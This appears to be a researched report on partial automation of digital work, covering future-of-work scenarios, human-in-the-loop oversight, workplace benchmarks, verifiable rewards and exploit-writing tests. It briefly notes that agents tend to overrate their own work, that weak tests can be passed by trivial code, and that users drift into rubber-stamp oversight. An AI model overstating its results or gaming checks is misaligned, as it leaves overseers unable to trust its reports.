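# Partial automation of digital work: what AI does as well as competent people, what remains hard for it, and why humans stay in the loop

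## What partial automation means, and where the human stands

Partial automation of digital work means that an AI system does some of a job's tasks without help while people do, direct or check the rest. Digital work is work whose inputs and outputs all pass through a computer, such as writing software, keeping accounts or answering customers by email. A task is one piece of work with its own result, such as a reconciled bank statement. A job is a set of tasks plus responsibility for them, so the person who holds the job answers to a client or an employer when a task goes wrong.

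Much of this automation now runs through agents, which are AI models that act in steps, using tools such as a browser, files and code, until they judge the task done. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent that handles receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the company's policy before trying again. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its instructions, its tools and the systems it can reach. An employer can therefore run the same model with or without a rule that a person must confirm every claim.

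### Two futures with the same AI

It is unclear how much of this work people will keep. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes five possible futures against which government departments can test their policies. The five fall under three trajectories, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. In the trajectory where progress continues, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by about 2030, outperforms them in certain domains, and can automate most of what a remote worker does.

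That trajectory splits into two scenarios. In "Augmented Growth", people stay "in the loop" for most tasks. They review outputs, deal with stakeholders, set strategy and direct teams of agents. Unemployment holds steady. In "Transformation Economy", firms push people "out of the loop" for most cognitive tasks, and agents carry out whole projects. People keep the final say on high-level strategy but overrule the AI less and less, and only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs.

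The officials scored AI capability at three out of five in both scenarios. The scenarios differ mostly in the conditions under which AI is used. In Augmented Growth, social and legal considerations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved. In Transformation Economy, an AI replacement costs much less than an employee, and competition from firms built around AI leads others to accept the legal risk of using it. The office attaches no probabilities to its scenarios and leaves out any response by the UK government, so they are not evidence that either future will happen. They are useful for distinguishing what AI can do from what people allow it to do without them, which are easy to confuse.

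### Automating a task, assisting a worker, automating a job

AI automates a task when it does the work itself, even if a person checks the result. It assists a worker when the person still does the task, but faster or better. To automate a job, AI would have to take over every task in it, and someone would have to decide who is responsible for the results.

The Government Office for Science, following the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, draws a similar line between "substitution exposure", where AI could do a task fully, more cheaply and without a person, and "complementary exposure", where AI takes some tasks and leaves others, or works alongside the employee. The balance varies a good deal by occupation. The office cites Anthropic figures that classed 79% of conversations in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, as automation in 2025 and 21% as augmentation. For managers and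 government officials, whose work involves more judgement, exposure is more often complementary. The office counts about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and about 70% in the UK, as exposed, but this means only that AI's abilities match some of the tasks in those jobs.

An invented example shows how much automating tasks can differ from automating a job. Suppose a tax adviser works 40 hours a week for small businesses. The hours below and the judgements about what AI could finish alone are assumptions.

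| Task | Hours a week | Could AI finish it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting clients' records and entering figures | 9 | Yes |
| Preparing routine returns | 8 | Yes |
| Looking up rules and writing file notes | 4 | Yes |
| Reminders, routine email and billing | 3 | Yes |
| Advising on choices, such as when to sell a business | 6 | No |
| Final review and signature | 4 | No |
| Disputes with the tax authority | 3 | No |
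| Meeting clients and finding new ones | 3 | No |

AI takes over 24 of the 40 hours, or 60%. The adviser gets back only some of those hours, because someone has to check the work. If each automated hour needs 15 minutes of extra checking, the checking takes 6 hours and the adviser gains 18, or 45% of the week. In general, if AI takes over a share *a* of the hours, and each of those hours needs *c* hours of checking, the gain is *a*(1 − *c*). The gain falls to 30% if checking takes half as long as doing the work, and to zero if it takes just as long.

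One task can also provide information needed for another. An adviser sorting a client's records may notice rent from a flat the client never mentioned, and ask about it at the next meeting. If AI sorts the records, the adviser needs another way to learn about the flat. The adviser also remains responsible for the whole return, however much of the work AI does. The adviser's signature covers every figure, including those the AI entered, and a client who receives a penalty notice will call the adviser about it.

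People can still lose their jobs when AI automates only part of the work. The adviser's existing clients now take 22 hours of human work a week (the 16 that AI could not do, plus 6 of checking), so one adviser can serve about 1.8 times as many clients as before. A firm with ten advisers keeps all ten if it can find that many new clients. If demand stays flat, it needs only five or six. They still do the whole job, but the others lose theirs. The two UK scenarios differ on this point. In Augmented Growth, most firms use AI to produce more, while in Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the roles that people can do remotely.

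### Why it matters which tasks go

In the example, AI took over the simpler half of the adviser's week. If it had taken the difficult advice and left the data entry, it might have automated the same share of hours but affected the adviser quite differently. *Beyond Job Displacement*, by the economists Autor and Thompson, bases its account of automation on whether the tasks a machine removes are expert or inexpert for the occupation.

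Their leading example is a pair of clerical jobs that both looked likely to disappear forty years ago. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic and left accounting clerks with complicated reconciliations and problem-solving. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%. Scanners and stock systems took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left them with counting and shelving. More people could now do the job, so employment rose by 175% and wages fell by 13%.

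Autor and Thompson followed 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018 to see whether the pattern holds more widely. They estimated the expertise each task requires from its written description, reasoning that specialised tasks need specialised words. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%, and employment tended to fall because fewer workers qualified. Separately, occupations that lost tasks tended to lose both pay and employment, as one would expect when there is less work to do.

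The data end before today's language models, and vocabulary is an indirect measure of skill. Still, the framework applies clearly to the tax adviser's week. The remaining work requires more expertise than before, so an experienced adviser's pay should rise. The same does not follow for a trainee in the same firm who used to spend the whole week on routine returns, because those returns were the trainee's expert work. Autor and Thompson describe the same split in software. Senior engineers shed boilerplate code and routine debugging and spend more time on design, while junior engineers lose the basic programming that used to be their way into the profession.

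For junior workers, Autor and Thompson predict lower starting pay and possibly more jobs, as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill enter the field. The Transformation Economy scenario is gloomier: entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors, while demand for experienced experts holds up. Which outcome is more likely depends on whether AI, after doing the basic work, leaves anything for less skilled, lower-paid people to do. If it doesn't, making the field easier to enter won't help. Either way, firms cannot all hire people who gained their experience elsewhere. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, residencies and simulators to provide some of that experience, as they already do in medicine and aviation.

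### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

How much time the adviser spends checking each week depends on the adviser's role in overseeing the AI. A human in the loop must approve or correct the AI's output before it takes effect, so the adviser reads and signs each return before it goes to the tax authority. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, so the agent files returns by itself while the adviser follows a log and stops anything that looks odd. With the human out of the loop, the agent files returns unsupervised, and the adviser learns of a mistake when the tax authority writes.

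These terms were already in use in the debate over robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applies "in the loop" to weapons that can deliver force only on a human command, and "on the loop" to weapons that a human operator oversees and can override. Usage is looser in civilian policy. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* accept both positions as forms of oversight. The Government Office for Science counts people as in the loop wherever they "retain meaningful oversight or decision making authority", which includes a good deal of watching as well as approving. Some of the workers in Augmented Growth would be on the loop by Human Rights Watch's stricter definition.

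The less an adviser supervises the AI, the more time the adviser saves. Approving every output took the adviser 6 hours a week and left a gain of 45%. If watching a log took 2 hours, the gain would be 55%. Only an adviser who checked nothing would gain the full 60%, and that adviser would still be answerable for every return. Employers therefore have a reason to reduce human oversight whether or not the AI has become more reliable.

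Three positions are too few to describe most real products. According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), graded scales of automation began with Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose five levels for AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), each named after the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same agent and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

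As an operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report on request. As a collaborator, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or has reached a step that requires permission. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot change the agent's course. The approver is in the loop for a few marked actions and out of it for many others, and Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by users in this role who have stopped paying attention.

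Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because the agent is identical at every level. A very able agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The argument is sound, though incomplete, and it fits the two UK scenarios, where equally capable AI leaves people in different positions. But developers and employers make this decision under competitive pressure, because a firm that keeps its people in the loop pays for their hours and its competitors may not.

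Users also move from in the loop to on the loop without being told to, supervising the agent instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that when a task takes dozens of actions, people sometimes tune out repeated requests for permission. Its coding agent therefore offers a mode in which the user reviews and approves a whole plan at the start and can still step in later. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, relayed by CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often, so they are still monitoring the agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so part of the oversight now depends on the agent recognising when to ask.

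### The work that people are expected to keep

Some work still needs a person because AI does it badly, rather than because of law or habit. The Government Office for Science lists AI's weaknesses most fully in the trajectory where progress slows. There, AI in 2030 outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, writes nearly all code, navigates well-known apps and websites, and matches a competent human assistant at well-scoped tasks. It remains weak at producing novel insights, completing open-ended tasks and retaining skills learned after deployment. Skilled people stay ahead in strategy, choosing goals, negotiation, forming relationships, and making decisions that are delicate or depend on values.

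This is a projection of what AI would still lack if progress slowed, and the office's other trajectories shorten the list. If progress merely continues, agents sustain working relationships and contribute to important scientific insights, while people typically still supply the high-level direction. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, also describes a human role that shrinks as progress gets faster. If progress stalls, AI needs detailed prompts, context and review from people. If it slows, people scope the tasks and review the important decisions, and if it continues, they set only the direction and the limits. In the fastest scenario, AI pursues broad strategic goals and can revise them itself. The two sets of scenarios are not fully independent, since the UK office lists Hamish Hobbs among its outside experts.

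Some of the work on the UK list that remains hard for AI has no fixed target: open-ended tasks, choosing goals and original insight. The rest involves other people and what they care about: judgements where values conflict, negotiation, and relationships that depend on trust.

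## How AI compares with competent workers on whole tasks

These lists of what people will keep are projections. To measure what AI can do now, researchers give it whole tasks and compare the results with a professional's. The outcome depends on which professional they choose and how they compare the work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, sets a high standard by requiring an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch in November 2026 and concluded that it "almost" qualifies, but this was one experienced user's judgment from trials without a fixed set of tasks. Formal tests usually compare the AI's work with that of one professional who did the same task, which is a lower and more definite standard.

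### Three ways to grade the same work

Suppose a homeowner needs a floor plan with measurements and gets one from an architect and one from an AI agent. Under a preference standard, an expert judges which plan is better or calls a tie. Under a rubric standard, a grader checks a plan against a list of requirements, and the score is the share it meets. Under an acceptance standard, the grader decides whether the client would accept the plan without corrections.

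The agent's plan might look cleaner than the architect's and meet 19 of 20 requirements, yet show one wall 30 centimetres too short. An expert who didn't measure the wall might prefer it, and it would score 95% on the rubric, but a builder couldn't use it. For an employer deciding whether to leave a task to AI, acceptance matters most, because someone has to find and fix whatever is wrong.

Beating a professional's work in a preference comparison can be harder than producing work a client would accept. An agent can lose to an outstanding professional with work that any client would have accepted, though it can also win with mediocre work if the professional's was worse.

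### Five tests of AI at work

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, compares three of the main tests. The broadest is GDPval, from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. One task is to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a price list, and another is to answer an inquiry about a government savings plan. The tasks took professionals seven hours on average. Experts compare each AI output with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

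APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Each takes an expert about two hours. The agent works without web access and has to find the right documents among duplicates and files about unrelated clients. Another AI model grades its answer against a rubric. The writers revised their tasks to make them harder for AI, so a low score partly reflects those revisions.

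*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses work that people had already done. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, bought samples of their past projects, added a few dozen from elsewhere and kept 240 in all. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One brief asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another asks for an arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. Half the projects took the professional 11.5 hours or less, but some took over 100, which raises the average to 28.9 hours.

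Three people judge whether each result satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project, but found that a deliverable could meet the listed requirements and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design, where it is hard to write down everything that matters.

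Agents' Last Exam, a larger test from the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, including finance, law and manufacturing. More than 300 experts took part. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 22.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) puts GPT-5.5 at 26.2%. For the hardest group of tasks, Clauday gives a pass rate of 2.6%, while the Berkeley announcement, quoted in The College Fix's *Far from human level*, says that every leading agent scored zero.

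Epoch AI built the smallest of the five tests, the Epoch Automation Reports, from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model gets its own workspace and Google account, along with about as much background information as a new employee would get, and attempts each task once, without human help.

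| Test | Tasks | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320, from 44 occupations | Tasks on which experts rate the AI's output better than or level with a professional's | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480, in banking, consulting and law | Success against a rubric, with an AI grader | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Projects on which the AI's work is acceptable and at least as good as the professional's | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
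| Agents' Last Exam | Over 1,500, from 55 occupations | Tasks passed | 24.0% (GPT-5.5, June 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11, from one research group | Average share of rubric items met | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |

These percentages depend on which tasks the test designers chose, so none of them measures the share of the economy's digital work that AI can do. Designers also disagree about how to choose the tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that a test of the strongest models should cover only the fields where such models are worth their price, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. When the test came out in early November, the best model scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) later ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first and criticised both GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields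 by their share of GDP or from a standard list of occupations.

### Why the top scores were 74% and 4%

In February 2026, the best model on GDPval won or tied 74% of its comparisons with professionals (60% wins and 14% ties), while the best model on the Remote Labor Index completed about 4% of the index's projects. Different models held the two records, but this explains little of the gap. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons at its highest effort setting. At a medium setting, it scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, according to the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

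GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test very different work. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and the results are documents, spreadsheets or emails. Most Remote Labor Index projects produce something to look at or listen to, such as a product animation or a set of room designs. AI models handle text better than images, sound and video. The Remote Labor Index also excludes back-end programming, which AI does well, because graders inspect every result in a web viewer and back-end code produces nothing to view. Mazeika and colleagues argue that their mix of projects is still closer to the real freelance market than that of earlier tests, which concentrated on software, research and writing.

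The two tests also apply different standards. A GDPval expert can prefer an AI's report that still needs corrections, while a Remote Labor Index grader has to reject work that a client would send back. The difference may be smaller in practice, because appearance could sway graders on either test. Brand and Burnham note that OpenAI, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety disclose little about how they get graders to think like a paying customer.

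The agents also had poor tools for multimedia work. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on Linux, the operating system in the test, so agents had to use less capable substitutes. In another setup, they relied on a separate Google model for video, which often garbled on-screen text.

Scale Labs sorted the first agents' failed projects by type, counting some under more than one. The work was of amateur quality in 45.6% of them and incomplete in 35.7%, as when a video stopped too soon. Technical faults such as corrupt or empty files affected 17.6%, and inconsistencies, such as a house that changed design from one view to the next, affected 14.8%. The successful projects mostly involved sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports, data retrieval or separating vocals from music.

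Brand and Burnham also suggested task length as an explanation, since the freelance projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks. Later results from the Remote Labor Index cast doubt on this explanation.

### From 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The announcement originally gave 16.1% for Fable 5, a figure preserved in Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

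On 240 projects, the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is an increase from about 6 acceptable results to about 38. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only about five projects, so their order could easily be due to chance. Fable 5 is about 18 projects ahead of Opus 4.8, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

The rise reflects more time, better tools and larger budgets as well as better models. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety added this step because agents tend to overrate their own work, and found that it improved results. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with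 $50 for the other two models and $30 for the agents at launch.

Still, extra time and software did little by themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer time limit and more software than the first agents, but it completed only about 4% of projects. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had much the same July setup as Fable 5, except for the budget, but did about half as well or worse. So most of the improvement probably comes from the models, though the published results do not show exactly how much.

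Fable 5 could also be an expensive way to get this work done. The freelance projects had a median price of $200 and an average price of $633. If Fable 5 used its full $150 limit on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each acceptable result would cost about $950. The actual cost is lower because most runs finished under the limit, but the client would also have to check all 240 results to find the 38 acceptable ones. Fable 5 would be much cheaper to use if the client could tell in advance which projects it would complete.

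These results are several months old. Fable 5 was the newest model on the July leaderboard, and newer models are better at operating software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Because weak computer use holds agents back on freelance projects, the best current models would probably score above 15.8%.

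### Why longer projects are not harder for AI

Researchers often describe an AI model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can reliably complete, measured by how long they take people. This assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The assumption works well in coding because longer tasks have more steps where an agent can fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake finishes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

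The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they took the professional and did not find the same pattern. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as that time increased.

Human hours are a poor guide to how hard these projects are for AI because they measure what is slow for people. The earbud project took a freelancer 60 hours, and Brand and Burnham suggest that multimedia projects take so long because they involve many fiddly details. An agent may get through such details quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety, current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Other work, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, is quick for a professional but out of reach for AI. An agent that can't follow the music will fail on even a short piece. In a set of coding tasks, by contrast, most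 of the work calls on similar skills, so longer tasks mainly give the agent more chances to go wrong.

This is an example of jagged capability, in which a system excels at some tasks and fails at others that people find no harder. It also weakens Brand and Burnham's suggestion that AI did worse on the freelance projects because they were longer. If length were the main obstacle, AI should do noticeably better on the shorter projects.

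Fable 5 had only about 38 successes across all the groups, and the other models had fewer, so the slight upward slope may be due to chance. The professionals also reported their own hours, although these roughly match what they earned. Job length might matter more once models gain the abilities they now lack. For now, a manager can't tell which freelance jobs AI can do from how long they take.

### How a 65% score can mean no finished work

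Epoch AI tested AI on its staff's work twice in 2026. Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job*, from early in the year, describes a trial on three tasks that staff had done, and AI failed all three. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a larger test in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong and colleagues say that every result would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it.

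A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose an agent produces ten research reports, and an editor checks each against a rubric of 20 items, such as whether the figures match the data and whether the conclusion follows from them. The editor publishes only reports that meet all 20. The agent meets 130 of the 200 items across the ten reports, or 65%.

| Pattern of results | Items met | Average score | Reports ready to publish |
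|---|---|---|---|
| All ten reports meet 13 items | 130 of 200 | 65% | 0 |
| Five reports meet all 20 items, five meet 6 | 130 of 200 | 65% | 5 |

The editor can't tell from the average alone which of these has happened. In the first case, the editor has to find and repair seven faults in every report. In the second, half the reports are finished, but the editor still has to find out which half. Epoch's results resemble the first case.

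The example also shows why the amount of finished work could rise suddenly. If each item has the same chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that a report meets all 20 is that probability raised to the 20th power.

| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An agent that improved from 65% to 90% on the rubric would still produce a perfect report only about one time in eight. At 99%, it would do so about four times in five. Perfect reports are more common than the table suggests because real errors tend to cluster. One wrong figure, for example, can spoil both a chart and the conclusion. An editor may also accept a report with a minor fault. But the last requirements an agent learns to meet are often the hardest. Hong and colleagues warn that the 65% of requirements the models met may have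 been the easier ones, so the models may be less than 65% of the way to automating the work.

Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the chart task had stayed in as a twelfth task with full marks, and every task counted equally, the average would have risen only from 65% to about 68%. But the number of tasks that AI could do acceptably would have risen from none to one, which matters more to Epoch's staff.

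Newer models have not passed the whole test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch's index of general AI ability, which combines many benchmarks. A model can therefore lead on general tests without being ready to work unsupervised in one particular office.

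Eleven tasks from a single research group are a small sample. The models also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people often revise a first draft after a colleague comments on it. The test is therefore a good guide to whether Epoch can hand over a task completely, but a less fair comparison between AI and a new employee, who could ask questions.

### What the tests leave out

Brand and Burnham criticise GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index for giving the agent a task that someone else has already defined. The agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result, whereas a freelancer would normally ask what the client meant and get feedback on a draft. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also give the agent the files it needs, so it doesn't have to search for them among others. APEX-Agents includes clutter to make the agent search, but Brand and Burnham could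 not say how closely this resembles a real office. All three tests also leave out a company's wider policies and strategy, which an employee would have to consider.

This is less of a problem for the Remote Labor Index, because freelancers often start a project knowing little about the client. But the index excludes projects that require direct contact with clients, such as customer service and tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. That leaves out much of the work that the Government Office for Science expects people to keep, including negotiation and forming relationships, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that AI could do it.

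Brand and Burnham also suspect that the tests understate what AI can do on the tasks they include. The early Remote Labor Index, for example, gave models poor tools and short time limits. APEX-Agents gives models 79 tools, many of which repackage common programming libraries that the models could use directly. Brand and Burnham think an ordinary coding agent would do better. In GDPval, OpenAI ran Claude models through their public website, which is how many people use them but may not produce their best work.

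So the test results may understate how well AI does a defined task and overstate how much of a job it would automate. These errors do not cancel out, because they concern different questions. An employer with better tools might get an acceptable design from a model that failed the test, and still need a person to find out what the client wants.

The scores also warrant some caution. About 5% of GDPval tasks are set at a time that has now passed, so an agent with web access can look up what happened. One such task asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025. Only 10 of the 240 Remote Labor Index projects are public, which helps keep the rest out of training data but makes the results harder for outsiders to check. The *Remote Labor Index* entry in Epoch AI's review of benchmarks has the label "Not enough info".

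Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores higher to be more useful, but as an assistant for separate tasks rather than a replacement for whole jobs. They compare the likely change to the effect of coding agents on programmers, who now do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

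## Verifiable tasks: why software and cybersecurity came first

AI does a larger share of programming than of most other digital work. According to an October 2026 securities filing by Anthropic, reported by Infobae, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Models have also become very good at breaking into software. The usual explanation is that both kinds of work are easy to check. A model can run a program's tests or attempt an attack, see whether it worked, and learn from the result, and it can repeat this an enormous number of times.

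### What makes a task verifiable

A task is verifiable if someone can check its result quickly, cheaply and reliably against an agreed criterion. Suppose a payroll company needs a function that counts the working days between two dates. Given a list of public holidays, everyone agrees on the right count. A computer can run a dozen test cases in a second or two, at almost no cost, and get the same result every time. A faulty function is also unlikely to pass if the tests include awkward cases, such as a holiday that falls on a Saturday, whereas a program that always printed "5" would pass if the only test had the answer 5.

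Verifiable tasks can be hard to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Other tasks are much harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

The diet's instructions are very clear, so it also shows that a task can be well specified without being verifiable. A vaguely specified task can also be easy to verify. A customer may report only that a website's login button "does nothing", which tells a programmer very little, but anyone can check the repair by pressing the button.

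Preparation can make a task easier to check. A teacher with an answer key can mark a maths problem at a glance, and a programmer with good test cases doesn't have to read every line of code. In a post on verifiability, Kim separates problems that come with their own check, such as a program with tests, from problems that only someone with the answer key can check. An answer key is enough to train a model, but it doesn't help a user who asks a new question and has no key.

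### How a model learns from a check

Developers use these checks in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task many times and is rewarded for the attempts that pass an automatic check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives two common checks: an exact match with a known answer, and unit tests, which run a piece of code to see whether it does what it should.

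The working-days function can illustrate one round of training, using invented numbers and a simplified version of a common method. The model writes eight versions of the function, which differ because its output is partly random. A computer runs each version against 12 tests. Two versions pass all 12 and receive a reward of 1, and the other six receive 0.

The average reward is 0.25, so each passing version scores 0.75 above the average and each failing version 0.25 below it. The training program adjusts the model's internal settings in proportion to these differences, making the choices in the passing versions more likely and those in the failing versions less likely. After this adjustment, the model might pass 27% of the time instead of 25%. Training on many thousands of problems this way can teach the model habits that work on new ones, such as checking what happens when both dates are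 the same, and nobody has to show it a correct solution.

If all eight of a model's attempts at a problem fail, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing. If it solves a harder problem only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 8% in eight attempts and 47% in 64. Checks that take little time and compute make it practical to score more attempts, so the model can practise on problems it can barely solve.

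They also make the process fast enough to be practical. Eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems require 80,000 checks. At two seconds per check, one computer finishes in under two days. An expert who needed 20 minutes per check would take about 13 years of full-time work.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), asks how far an AI can "practice" a task. Practice requires many attempts, a fresh start for each one and a way to reward the good ones. A company can rerun a test suite a million times, which it cannot do with a product launch.

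### Wei's prediction

Wei turns this reasoning into a prediction called "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger at tasks that are easy to check.

One argument for the law is that neural networks learn most from many small adjustments, each based on a clear signal, and fast, accurate checks supply both. Wei's leading example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. It can search for the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 smaller ones, because a computer can measure any arrangement the system proposes. Computer-checked mathematical proofs suit training for the same reason.

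Wei also argues that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker because there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. As Wei acknowledges, a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular.

The law is also hard to refute, because if AI fails at a checkable task, people can always say the task isn't solvable yet. In the video game Slay the Spire, a computer can tell at once whether the player has won. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model wins 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Further training might close that gap, as Wei would predict. But an employer can't assume AI can already do a task just because the result is easy to check.

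### Software and cybersecurity in 2026

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from earlier in 2026, on a range of coding and security tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks through a computer's command line | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Internal database migration tasks | Move databases from one system to another | 42.7% | 63.9% |
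| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | The same, with newly discovered flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |

Models may have read about the older flaws in ExploitBench during training, so OpenAI built a second version from flaws found in the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version. The gap may be partly because Astra remembered some older flaws and partly because the new ones are harder to exploit. The rise from 5.5% to 39% on recent flaws is better evidence of improvement. During the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

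OpenAI ran these attacks without the safeguards that make the public version refuse to write exploits. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best models anyone can download are only six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity.

Attacks are easier to verify than defences. An attacker can check whether their code ran on the target machine. A defender can check that a repair blocks a particular attack, but no test can prove that a company's network has no other way in. If verifiability matters as much as Wei argues, training should improve AI's ability to carry out attacks more readily than its ability to secure a whole network.

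Some coding scores barely rose. On DeepSWE, another software engineering test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% and Astra 74.1%. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, leads the GDPx test with 19.3% across 11 fields. Yet Kan and colleagues call it "bad" at software engineering, one of the fields where training should work best.

Kan and colleagues also find OpenAI's latest models extremely unpleasant to work with, which they blame on very heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor example data. They are guessing from outside the company, but their explanation fits a limitation of reinforcement learning, which can use tests to reward a model for working code without rewarding it for being pleasant to work with.

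### How METR measures task length

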